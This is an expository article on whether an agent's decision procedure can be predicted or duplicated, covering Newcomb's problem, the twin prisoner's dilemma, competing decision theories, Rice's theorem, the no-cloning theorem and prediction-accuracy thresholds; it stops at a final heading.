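# Whether an agent's complex decision procedure can be predicted or duplicated in advance

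## What does it mean to predict or duplicate a decision procedure?

In decision theory and game theory, a decision procedure is whatever takes an agent from its situation to its choice. It may be a program, if the agent is software, or the habits, calculations and rules of thumb in a person's brain. Much of the theory of choice assumes a lone agent whose surroundings don't depend on what it is about to do. A smaller family of problems concerns agents whose choices someone else has already predicted, or who decide in the same way as someone else. Philosophers have argued about these problems since the late 1960s, mostly by stipulating that the prediction or similarity exists. How either could arise when the procedure is complicated is a separate question, which first requires a few distinctions.

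### Procedures and their tables

A decision table lists the choices a procedure makes in a stated set of situations, but not how it reaches them. Suppose a bookseller wants a computer to answer offers for an old atlas, and buyers may offer any whole number of dollars from 1 to 6. She tries two programs. One accepts any offer of at least 4. The other squares the offer and accepts if the result is greater than 10. Both accept offers of 4, 5 and 6 and reject the rest, so they have the same decision table.

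| Offer | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At least 4" | reject | reject | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| Offer times itself | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| "Greater than 10" | reject | reject | reject | accept | accept | accept |

The two programs carry out different steps but produce the same table. Two procedures match over a set of situations when they give the same choice in every one of them, so these two match over whole-dollar offers from 1 to 6. They do not match over all offers, since at $3.50 the first program rejects and the second accepts, because 3.5 times 3.5 is 12.25. A third program could produce the same table without arithmetic by looking up each offer in a stored list, but it would have no answer for $3.50 unless the bookseller had put one in. Infinitely many programs share this table, since a programmer can always add steps without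 changing the answers.

Cognitive scientists have their own terms for the distinction. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a posting in a University of Southampton discussion archive, explains that "strong equivalence" requires the same program, whatever hardware runs it, while "weak equivalence" requires only the same outputs for the same inputs.

A predictor is a party that forms an expectation of an agent's choice before the agent makes it. Predicting a single choice requires one entry of the table. A customer who has twice seen the bookseller's computer accept $5 can expect it to accept $5 again, even if he knows nothing about multiplication. Predicting the whole table requires knowing more than that. A customer who has seen one offer of $2 fail and one of $5 succeed still cannot tell what would happen at $3 or $4.

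Duplicating the procedure is different from predicting what it will do. Anyone with a working copy of the second program can run it on each offer and write out the table, given enough time, and can also find out about $3.50. But someone who has copied the program and never run it may have no idea what it will do. Two agents might even have the same procedure without either knowing it. The extreme case of duplication is a whole-agent copy, which duplicates everything in the agent that could affect any of its choices. For a human being, that might mean a double built atom by atom.

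### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known problem about prediction, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who stands before two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already predicted this choice. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and it is empty if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this except the prediction.

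| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Game theorists say that taking both *dominates* taking one, because it is better whatever the prediction was. Yet if the predictor is good, most people who take both boxes leave with $1,000, and most who take one leave with a million. The predictor need not be magical or perfect for this conflict to arise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives it a record of 99% correct predictions, and a much lower accuracy would still leave a puzzle.

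### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

The other standard case has two agents and no predictor. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences. Theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and they replace the sentences with numbers, where more is better. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the game looks like this, the agent's own payoff first:

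| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The order of the payoffs makes this a dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a lone defector must do best, followed by two cooperators, then two defectors, and finally a lone cooperator. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both follow that reasoning, they get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Some writers also require that mutual cooperation give each player at least the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. These numbers meet that condition, since 3 is more than 2.5.

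Now suppose the players are psychological twins who think alike and know it, but sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. They will probably make the same choice, even though neither has any influence on the other. The two outcomes in the table where their choices differ are therefore very unlikely, and impossible if the twins are perfectly alike.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take a visible $1,000 or leave it, and receives $1 million if and only if the *other* leaves his thousand. The other prisoner's choice plays the role of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Lewis argued that nobody needs to announce a prediction beforehand. The problem requires only a process that the agent cannot affect, whose outcome would justify a prediction of what the agent does and determines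 whether the agent gets the million. His favourite example is simulation, in which someone makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the predicament, and sees what it does.

That argument connects prediction and duplication. Lewis's examples of replicas range from a flesh-and-blood double to a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus and marks on paper. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, such as one's fellow prisoner. He may be a poor replica, but Lewis held that even a poor one can have some predictive power. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites arguments by Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez that the puzzles differ significantly. The payoffs can also differ slightly. In Lewis's version, defecting always gains exactly $1,000, whereas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against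 a defector.

### How three decision theories choose

An agent who follows *causal decision theory* ranks acts by what they bring about. The predictor has already finished and the twin is in another room, so the agent assigns the same probability to the box being full, or to the twin cooperating, whichever act it considers. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the probability. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the twin cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*q*, so the agent defects.

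*Evidential decision theory* treats an act as evidence about the world and ranks it by how good the world probably is, given that the agent performs it. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so the agent takes one. If her twin is certain to make the same choice she does, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates.

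*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may be computed in more than one place. The agent asks what would follow from each possible output. The predictor's expectation came from a model of the function, and the twin computes the same function, so in the agent's reasoning both the expectation and the twin's choice vary with the output. She therefore takes one box and cooperates with her twin.

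The evidential and functional agents act alike here for different reasons, but they act differently in a hypothetical case where smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A simple evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, though on some refined versions of the theory she smokes. The functional agent smokes because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and runs no copy of it, so she does not imagine it changing with her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they do not yet have a satisfactory account of how to reason about a function giving a different output from the one it gives, which is logically impossible.

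Philosophers still disagree about which of the three theories is right. Lewis would take both boxes, and he would defect however alike the two prisoners were. But the question of whether a predictor or a twin exists at all is the same under all three theories.

### Commitments that others foresee

Prediction also matters to people who want others to predict them. An agent makes a credible commitment when it binds itself to a future act and others have reason to believe it will follow through. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 but who would like to pay only $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher doesn't help if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost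 him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. This makes his claim true, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

The bet works by changing what the seller expects. If the seller never hears of it, he will hold out for $19,000 as before, and the buyer will have given up his freedom to agree and gained nothing. Schelling called the device "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. He also imagined two people who bargain by letter, each able to bind himself by signing. If their letters cross in the post, both are bound to incompatible prices and no sale takes place. Even if the seller knows about the bet, it may not hold, because he might find the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer.

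Some promises are not backed by anything like the house buyer's $5,000 bet. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Yudkowsky and Soares retell, an agent is dying in the desert and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a causal agent sees nothing to gain by paying. An evidential agent also refuses, since she is already safe and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver probably leaves them both behind. A functional agent pays, and gets the lift because the driver can foresee the payment. Here the agent's decision procedure has to back the promise, and it can do so only if the driver can tell what that procedure will yield. Detecting lies is one way to tell; a software agent might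 instead let the other party read its program.

### Three routes to a match

A driver, a twin or a stranger might match an agent by chance. Two booksellers who have never heard of each other might both refuse anything under $4, with no common reason for it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this kind of coincidence with two pink calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. If the buyer in Paris had picked a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

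The two parties could also make the same choice because they have something in common. Sometimes they share an origin, as do two copies of one program or two people with the same upbringing. Sometimes they share only the problem they are solving. Two calculators of quite different design, on opposite sides of the globe, will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, because any working calculator must. Lewis pointed out that two prisoners may decide alike because they are both rational, but also because they are prone to the same irrationality.

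One party may instead have studied the other. The predictor in Newcomb's problem, for example, need not resemble the agent at all. She might use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and she might learn about a single choice or many.

A complex procedure may be no harder to predict or duplicate than a simple one. The bookseller could make either of her programs a thousand times longer without changing a single answer, and a customer with $5 cares about only one of the answers. But each added detail may also be one more place where another procedure could differ or an observer could go wrong. Does complexity protect an agent from a match, and does it protect equally against matches that come from accident, kinship and study?

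## How much of an agent must be reproduced to match one of its decisions?

A copy of the whole agent, placed in the same surroundings, would match every decision the agent makes. But the bookseller's customer needed only two accepted offers of $5 to predict that a third would be accepted. Most predictors know more than that customer but have much less than a full copy. How much they need depends on how much of the agent affects the choice, and people who have thought about Newcomb's problem disagree sharply about that.

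### The double in the mirror

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagined about as complete a copy of an agent as there could be. A traveller crossing a plain comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror, pushes a hand against it and feels flesh. The universe is symmetric, and the hand belongs to a double, a perfect replica except that left and right are reversed. The universe is also deterministic, meaning that each state fixes the next, so the double always does what the traveller does. If the traveller kills a bird with a stone, a second bird dies on the other side.

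By throwing, the traveller makes certain that the double throws too, but without causing the double's throw. Similarly, when the double runs from a snake, it runs because it fears the snake in front of it, not because the traveller is running. Leslie calls this relation "quasi-causation". It holds in both directions and can also hold backwards in time. A computer model that works faster than the person it copies will reach each choice first, and Leslie uses such a model to explain how a predictor he calls Professor Laplace could always be right in Newcomb's problem.

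The professor's model of the person is useless without models of the boxes and of whatever else the person interacts with, because someone who tries to choose at random may be swayed by some trivial sight or sound. To record every detail of a brain at one instant, he would apparently have to destroy it with X-rays. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also limits how exactly he can know both where the brain's particles are and how they are moving. Small errors would grow quickly, much as a spectator's gravitational pull soon alters the paths of billiard balls on a frictionless table. Anyone who wanted to match everything a person does would face all of these obstacles, which leaves open whether someone who only wants to predict the choice about the boxes would face them too.

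### Twenty-seven letters

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that a predictor must reproduce the whole chooser to predict a single choice. He imagines someone facing the two boxes in Newcomb's problem who grows irritated with the predictor. She reminds him of Andrew, a patronising summer camp counsellor who once scolded him for hiding candy bars under his bed. To test how well she can follow his thoughts, he counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar". The total is 27, an odd number, and opening only one box would be an odd thing to do, so he opens one. In a later version, the choice depends on the letters in the name of an obscure childhood friend.

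To foresee that choice, a predictor has to know about the camp, the counsellor and the mood that brought them to mind. Aaronson concludes that predicting the choice is "you-complete", meaning as hard as predicting anything else about the person. He models the term on "NP-complete", which describes problems so hard that a fast method for one would yield a fast method for every problem in a large class. He also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, because a perfect simulation of multiplication *is* multiplication. By that definition, a reliable predictor runs a second instance of the chooser. The chooser can't tell which of the two he is, so he should take only one box, because he may be the simulation whose choice determines what the predictor puts in it.

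The essay *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* objects to this last step. A chooser knows that he is conscious, so if we stipulate that the simulation isn't, he knows that he isn't the simulation. Aaronson could reply that a perfect simulation would be conscious. It would be harder for him to answer the case of a predictor who reproduces only a small part of the chooser. A chooser who remembers the candy bars has little reason to think he might be a simulation that contains only some reasoning about two boxes. Aaronson's case for taking one box therefore depends on his claim that predicting the choice requires a copy of the chooser.

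Aaronson's readers challenged that claim at once. One said the predictor only has to predict which box the chooser will pick, and that a small part of the chooser's brain might determine that choice. Aaronson answered that a chooser *could* base the decision on any feeling or memory he liked, so whoever can predict the decision can predict the rest. Another reader, signing as Cheshire Cat, doubted that people have so much freedom, since a person can do only a limited amount of thinking before choosing. Aaronson then stated his claim more carefully, saying that the predictor must be able to predict the number of boxes the chooser takes and any other aspect of the chooser or his surroundings "to which that choice might be sensitive".

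How much a predictor needs to know depends on whether she must predict every procedure a chooser might use or only the one he does use. To succeed with every possible procedure, she needs access to everything in him, because each part of him is used by some possible rule. But an actual chooser follows one procedure, and much of what he remembers may make no difference to it. The letter-counting rule is extremely sensitive to detail, since adding or removing a single letter of the counsellor's name reverses the answer. A predictor who knows 26 of the letters but has no idea whether there is a 27th can do no better than chance. If the chooser instead takes one box whenever a predictor has a good record, she doesn't need to know the counsellor's name.

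This doesn't refute Aaronson's argument, because the predictor also needs some reason to think that the chooser won't start counting letters. For that, she must know what kind of rule he follows as well as what it yields. She still needs much less than a copy of him, and might learn what kind of rule he follows by asking him or by watching what he does in similar cases.

### A smaller predictor

Nate Soares, who proposed functional decision theory with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in notes to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that little of an agent must be reproduced to match one of its decisions. Carlsmith had written about two copies of a deterministic program in rooms light-years apart. Each copy has a whiteboard and receives exactly the same inputs, so if one draws a demon kitten eating a windmill, the other does too. Carlsmith argued that, in this sense, each copy controls what happens in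 a room it can never affect.

Soares agrees that matching the drawing takes a copy of the entire mind. But he says two agents need to share only the procedure that makes their choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to match on that choice, and this procedure is far smaller. It is a decision fragment, the part of an agent that settles its choice in one kind of problem. Philosophers often call the predictor in Newcomb's problem Omega, and Soares gives Omega a little sister, Omicron. Omicron has no idea what a given person will draw, but she can easily work out whether that person will take one box, because she has reproduced only the fragment that makes that choice.

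His other example is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. Either hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both and is worth more to each. Soares imagines facing Carlsmith across a room in a game that, after a little arithmetic, turns out to be a stag hunt. Both men recognize this, do the same calculation, add some reasoning about the other player and reach the same conclusion. If they were instead asked to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if the two pictures had the same content, they might both aim for something obvious. Soares expects that they would still fail to match, because a funny picture depends on too much that is peculiar to each man.

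Carlsmith found this way of talking coherent and did not dispute that a fragment could be enough for a match, but he had doubts about control. If his algorithm also ran in a squid-like creature ten light-years away, he said, it would still feel to him as though he were controlling something far away, because he identifies with his whole self. When Soares described the algorithm as governing both parties, Carlsmith asked whether he didn't control the algorithm's output. Soares answered that the algorithm controls the output of *him*, and that he could not make it take two boxes however hard he tried. By then they were mostly arguing about what "you" refers to. Carlsmith's essay had already allowed for imperfect twins. If copying introduces small errors, or one twin gets a blue hat and the other a red one, their drawings may differ while their choices of button stay closely correlated.

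There are countless possible drawings but only two things to do with the boxes, so a predictor who knows nothing about the agent can be right about the boxes half the time by tossing a coin. Some of Omicron's apparent skill therefore comes from being asked an easier question. She might do quite well with the drawing too if she only had to say whether it would contain an animal. But the number of answers can't explain all of the difference, because the letter-counting chooser also has just two options and Omicron would have no way to predict his choice.

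The stag hunt also needs more than arithmetic. Suppose half a stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If the other hunter hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p*, which is better than the hare only when *p* is above three quarters. Both players can calculate this correctly and still choose differently because one trusts people and the other doesn't. Soares's "bit of reasoning about the other player" has to supply *p*, and for many people that reasoning may draw on a lifetime of being helped or let down. The fragment is small only if both players also have a simple way of estimating *p*.

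### When the whole agent enters the choice

Soares thinks agents can partly control how much of them must be reproduced to match a decision. If a person draws whatever comes to mind, the wind on his face and his last train of thought affect the drawing. He can let such things affect a choice between boxes too, as Aaronson's irritated chooser does. Or he can reduce the problem to a few numbers and a rule, so that most of what makes him who he is doesn't affect the choice.

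In Newcomb's problem, a chooser gains nothing by being hard to predict. Aaronson considers a chooser who takes one box with probability *p*, and a predictor who can't foresee the choice but knows *p* and fills the opaque box with that same probability. The chooser can expect $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is $500,500 if he tosses a fair coin and the full $1,000,000 if he always takes one box. A chooser persuaded by this calculation has a reason to keep his choice simple and let others see that it is simple. A convinced two-boxer is just as easy to predict, since he takes both boxes whatever anyone expected. One of Aaronson's readers observed that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether each chooser had heard of it and accepted it.

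Soares grants that people who haven't made up their minds are different. Someone torn between causal and functional decision theory usually decides by a messy collection of rules of thumb, and the outcome can depend on their personality and on which arguments they have just heard. More of the person affects the choice, and the procedure is more specific to them. For such a person, Soares says, "their decision algorithm" and "them" come close to meaning the same thing. Soares says this doesn't apply to him because he has already thought the matter through.

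This concession applies to many people. Anyone who meets Newcomb's problem for the first time is likely to waver, as is anyone who finds both arguments convincing. Omicron may be reliable with people who have settled on a rule and much less reliable with others. The size of the fragment therefore varies between agents, and within one agent over time. For example, a long argument with a friend could temporarily enlarge it.

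But a person can waver and still behave like many other people. Leslie points out that quasi-causation doesn't require two agents to have the same structure. Two bows may shoot their arrows at nearly the same speed even though the whorls in their wood differ. The products of British public schools, he says, often do ludicrously similar things, and cross-sections of their brains wouldn't reveal why. A man and a frog both pull back a limb when a pin pricks it, and to that extent each is a replica of the other. A predictor who had studied one could predict something about the other without a model of either brain.

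### What makes two procedures the same?

If two agents can share a fragment while differing in everything else, there should be a standard for deciding whether they share it, and functional decision theory badly needs one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it. If the agent is deterministic and the predictor represents her perfectly, the agent and the representation always give the same answer. If the representation has flaws, or the agent is partly random, the dependence is weaker but remains. Similarly, one calculator's answer is good evidence of another's, even though a cosmic ray might have struck either one's circuits.

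A functional agent must be able to tell computations of her function from mere statistical regularities. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) describes a twin dilemma in which the other player runs only "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. Soares and Levinstein don't specify how close the approximation must be. They acknowledge that a full statement of the theory needs an account of similarity between algorithms, and they leave that to future work.

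William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that the physical facts about a process don't determine which algorithm it runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one would show none, and omits it wherever an ordinary one would show it. Given 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the machine adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result. But if people there write a minus sign in front of positive numbers, the two machines carry out the same calculation and differ only in notation. MacAskill argues that the physical facts about the machines fit both readings, and that the same is true of any physical process, including a predictor's simulation. Whether the agent should take one box or both would then depend on whether the simulation's states are read as running her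 algorithm.

He adds that most accounts of physical computation match a system's states to a program's steps, and that this can be done in many ways. Part of the US economy might happen to fit the agent's algorithm under one of these matchings. A functional agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice of boxes. A stricter account could require the match to hold even for inputs the system never received, which would probably exclude the economy. It wouldn't help with the foreign calculator, because both interpretations of that machine fit every sum anyone could enter.

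A defender of functional decision theory can reply that if there is no fact about which computation a physical system carries out, as MacAskill argues, then a mind can't be a computation, though many philosophers and scientists think it is. This reply shows that other theories face the same problem, but it doesn't solve it. Another defence treats the agent's suppositions about her function as part of her own picture of the world, like her probabilities, with no external fact that makes them right or wrong. But then two careful agents with the same evidence could interpret the predictor differently and make different choices without either being mistaken.

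To avoid part of the difficulty, the philosopher Schwarz proposes that the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" in this problem, instead of supposing that a mathematical function gives an output it does not in fact give. Some possible people fit this description, which does not specify the steps by which they reach A. The agent would still have to decide what else to imagine changing along with the kind of person she is.

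The objection is much weaker against the claim that a predictor can match an agent. A match requires only the same choices, and the set-up of Newcomb's problem fixes what counts as the same choice. The predictor either puts the million in the box or leaves it out, and reinterpreting the symbols in her notebook doesn't change which she did. Similarly, if a shopkeeper there used the foreign calculator to make out bills, the customers' payments would show what its minus sign meant. In another of MacAskill's cases, the predictor runs no simulation and knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two.

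Two agents can also match in one decision for unrelated reasons. Leslie describes two people who each swallow twenty aspirins, one because he thinks they will cure him and the other because he hopes they will kill him. Nothing in their natures connects them, and Leslie doesn't count this as quasi-causation. If both learned the true effect of twenty aspirins, their acts would probably differ. Comparing two agents in several situations is therefore a better test of whether they share a fragment than comparing them in one.

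### Rice's theorem

It may be hard to establish that two programs match even when everyone agrees on what counts as the same output. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties that depend only on what answer, if any, a program gives to each input, and not on how the program is written. "Accepts an offer of $4" is such a property. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

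The bookseller example shows why. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program accepts an offer of $4. For any program P, they could write a new program that runs P until it finishes and then accepts every offer. The new program accepts $4 exactly when P finishes, so they could use the checker to find out whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for all programs. The same holds for the property "has the same decision table as the bookseller's first program", so nobody can build a universal detector of matches.

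But people rarely need a universal detector. They usually want to know whether two particular programs agree, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that they do. The bookseller's two programs, for example, agree on every positive whole-dollar offer, not just the six in the table, because the squares of 1, 2 and 3 are less than 10 and the square of any whole number from 4 upwards is at least 16. Nobody has to run either program to prove this. The proof is even shorter when two machines hold identical program texts, receive identical inputs and use no randomness.

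A deadline also removes the obstacle. Turing's result depends on programs that may run forever, but a bookseller who promises a reply within a second can treat silence as a refusal. Anyone who has copies of two programs with such a deadline can then compare them on every situation in a finite list. But the list may be long. If a choice depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, there are 1,073,741,824 possible situations, and testing them at one per second takes about 34 years. If a decision fragment uses only five of those facts, there are 32 situations, and someone who knows which five can test them all in about half a minute.

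### Can anyone copy a person?

Nobody has a person's program text to compare, and physics may prevent anyone from duplicating a brain. Aaronson raised this possibility lightheartedly in the discussion of his post and later explored it in a long essay on free will and physics. The obstacle would be the no-cloning theorem, according to which no physical process can exactly duplicate an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

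Any two quantum states have an overlap, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement can distinguish them with certainty. This overlap stays the same as the states evolve, as long as nothing outside disturbs the system. But if a machine copied both states, each would become a pair, and the overlap *s* would become *s* × *s*. The two numbers are equal only when *s* is 0 or 1, so no machine can copy both states if their overlap is in between. Measuring the state first doesn't help, because a measurement generally disturbs it and reveals only part of the information needed to copy it.

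The no-cloning theorem rules out copying a person only if unknown quantum states affect what the person does. For that to happen, the brain must amplify very small events until they change which nerve cells fire. There must also be no coarser description, such as a list of the connections between the cells and their strengths, that already fixes the person's behaviour. If there is one, a copier can ignore the quantum states, much as someone copying a computer program can ignore the individual electrons in the chip. Aaronson treats it as an open question whether brains meet these conditions. Critics reply that he overstates the precision a predictor needs, since predictions of ordinary accuracy are enough to raise the puzzle in Newcomb's problem.

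Ordinary quantum randomness would not be enough for Aaronson. As the calculations with *p* showed, a predictor who knows the chances can create Newcomb's problem without knowing the outcome, and Aaronson made this point about a predictor who knew the quantum state of the chooser's brain. So in his later essay he considers whether some of the relevant states might go back to the initial conditions of the universe, so that nobody could learn them in advance or even assign them reliable probabilities.

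Gidney (2016) questions whether the theorem would prevent even a brain that did compute with quantum states from being duplicated. Quantum information must interact with the rest of the brain to affect behaviour, and someone running that brain on a quantum computer could learn a little from each interaction until they knew the state well enough to duplicate it. Gidney adds that this method would fail if new unknown states kept arriving, or if the brain were entangled with something outside the machine, such as another brain. When two systems are entangled, neither has a complete description of its own.

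How much the theorem would matter to prediction depends on whether a predictor needs a copy of the whole agent or only a fragment. If Aaronson is right that a reliable predictor must hold a copy of the whole agent, and also right that the brain can't be copied, then nobody can reliably predict what a person will do in Newcomb's problem. If Soares is right, Omicron can't reproduce the drawings of a person whose brain can't be copied, but she can still predict that someone who long ago settled on taking one box will take one box.

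## How accurate must a prediction be before it should affect a choice?

An evidential agent who meets Omicron, or any other fallible predictor, can calculate how accurate the predictor must be before the prediction should affect the agent's choice, and the threshold is surprisingly low. A causal agent accepts the calculation but thinks it has no bearing on which boxes to take.

### Thresholds for an evidential agent

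Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the agent makes. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*. Taking both is worth $1,000 plus $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*), because a two-boxer gets the million only if the predictor was wrong. One box is better when

1,000,000*p* > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin is good enough.

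Lewis gave a more general version. If *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, the predictor's accuracy, averaged over the two choices, must exceed (1 + *r*)/2. For someone who badly needs money, *r* may be much larger than 0.001. If the thousand is worth a tenth as much to her as the million, the threshold is 55%. Lewis noted that causal and evidential agents both take the thousand when accuracy is below the threshold.

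A predictor may be better at recognizing one-boxers than two-boxers. Let *a* be the chance that she expects one box if the agent takes one, and *b* the chance that she expects one box if the agent takes both. Then taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *a*, and taking both is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × *b*. Taking one box is better when *a* − *b* is more than 0.001. This difference, the prediction gap, is the chance that a predictor expects an act if the agent performs it, minus the chance that she expects it if the agent doesn't. If she predicts both choices with the same accuracy *p*, the gap is 2*p* − 1, which is more than 0.001 when *p* is more than 0.5005.

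Twins in the prisoner's dilemma need to be much more alike than that. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let *m* be the chance that the other twin makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*m*, and defecting has one of *m* + 5(1 − *m*), or 5 − 4*m*. Cooperating is better when *m* exceeds 5/7, about 71%. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a version with prison sentences. Two clones each get 1 year if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess, and if only one confesses, she goes free while the other gets 10 years. Silence leads to an average of 10 − 9*m* years in prison and confession to 5*m*, so the threshold is again 5/7.

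How accurate a prediction must be depends on the payoffs. If the twins fail to match, a defector gets 5 points more than a cooperator. If they match, cooperators get 2 points more than defectors, so the odds of a match must be better than 5 to 2 to favor cooperating. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer does better by $1,001,000 if the predictor is wrong, and a one-boxer does better by $999,000 if the predictor is right, so odds just above even are enough to favor one-boxing.

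### How accuracy can mislead

Suppose that 70 of every 100 people take one box. A predictor who knows nothing about them and always expects one box will be right 70% of the time, but she fills the box for everybody, including the 30 who take both. Another predictor studies each person and is right less often, but her predictions depend on what each person will do.

| | One-boxers she expects to take one | Two-boxers she expects to take one | Correct | Prediction gap |
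|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always expects one box | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% | 0 |
| Studies each person | 42 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 66% | 0.4 |

Even an evidential agent should take both boxes when facing the predictor with the better record, and will collect $1,001,000. With the predictor who studies people, the expected payoff is $600,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both.

Match rates can mislead in the same way. If two strangers each cooperate 90% of the time, independently, they make the same choice 82% of the time, which is above 5/7. But each cooperates just as often when the other defects, so cooperating with such a stranger yields 2.7 on average, while defecting yields 4.6. The 5/7 threshold applies only if the other player is as likely to match a defection as a cooperation.

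The gap that matters to an evidential agent is the one that remains after she accounts for everything else she knows, and it can be zero even when the gap over a whole population is large. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Suppose the groups are the same size and 90% of each follow the tendency. The predictor is then right 90% of the time, and the gap across both groups is 0.8. But an agent who knows that she is Scottish, and knows how the predictor works, already knows that the box is full. Her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so her own gap is zero and she should take both boxes.

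### Does the predictor know more than the agent?

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proved a theorem about this. His agent, Alice, has a system that forms beliefs and a separate one that makes decisions, and her belief system doesn't know for certain what her decision system will do. The predictor estimates the probability that Alice will take one box, then puts in the million with that probability. Alice believes that the predictor started with the same assumptions as she did and has all of her information, and perhaps more. If she learned the estimate, she would adopt it as her own.

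Let *q* be Alice's probability that she will take one box, and let *v* be the variance she assigns to the predictor's estimate, which measures how far she expects the estimate to differ from *q*. If she takes one box, the probability that the box is full rises from *q* to *q* + *v*/*q*. If she takes both, it falls to *q* − *v*/(1 − *q*). The prediction gap is the difference between these two probabilities, *v*/(*q*(1 − *q*)). With the usual prizes, Alice should take one box if the gap is more than 0.001.

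For example, suppose Alice thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and that the predictor's estimate is equally likely to be 60% or 40%. If she takes one box, that suggests the estimate was probably 60%, and the chance of a full box is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. If she takes both, the chance is 48%. The gap is 0.04, but taking one box is worth $520,000 on average, while taking both is worth $481,000. Even estimates of 51.6% and 48.4% would put the gap just above the threshold.

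If the predictor knows nothing about Alice that she doesn't know herself, the estimate equals *q*, the variance is zero and she should take both boxes. If she expects the predictor to be almost certain of her choice while she is still unsure, the gap is close to 1. If she is 99.9% sure that she will take one box, the gap depends entirely on whether the predictor could have foreseen the one occasion in a thousand when she takes both. If nobody could have foreseen it, her evidential reasoning favours taking both, although she is almost certain that she won't. If she is completely certain of her choice, the gap can't be calculated, because the calculation requires conditioning on a choice to which she assigns zero probability.

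When one person predicts another's choice, each usually knows something about the person choosing that the other doesn't. Hoang's theorem doesn't cover that case, but he expects the same general pattern to hold, with taking one box looking better the more information the predictor has that the agent lacks.

### Why a causal agent ignores the record

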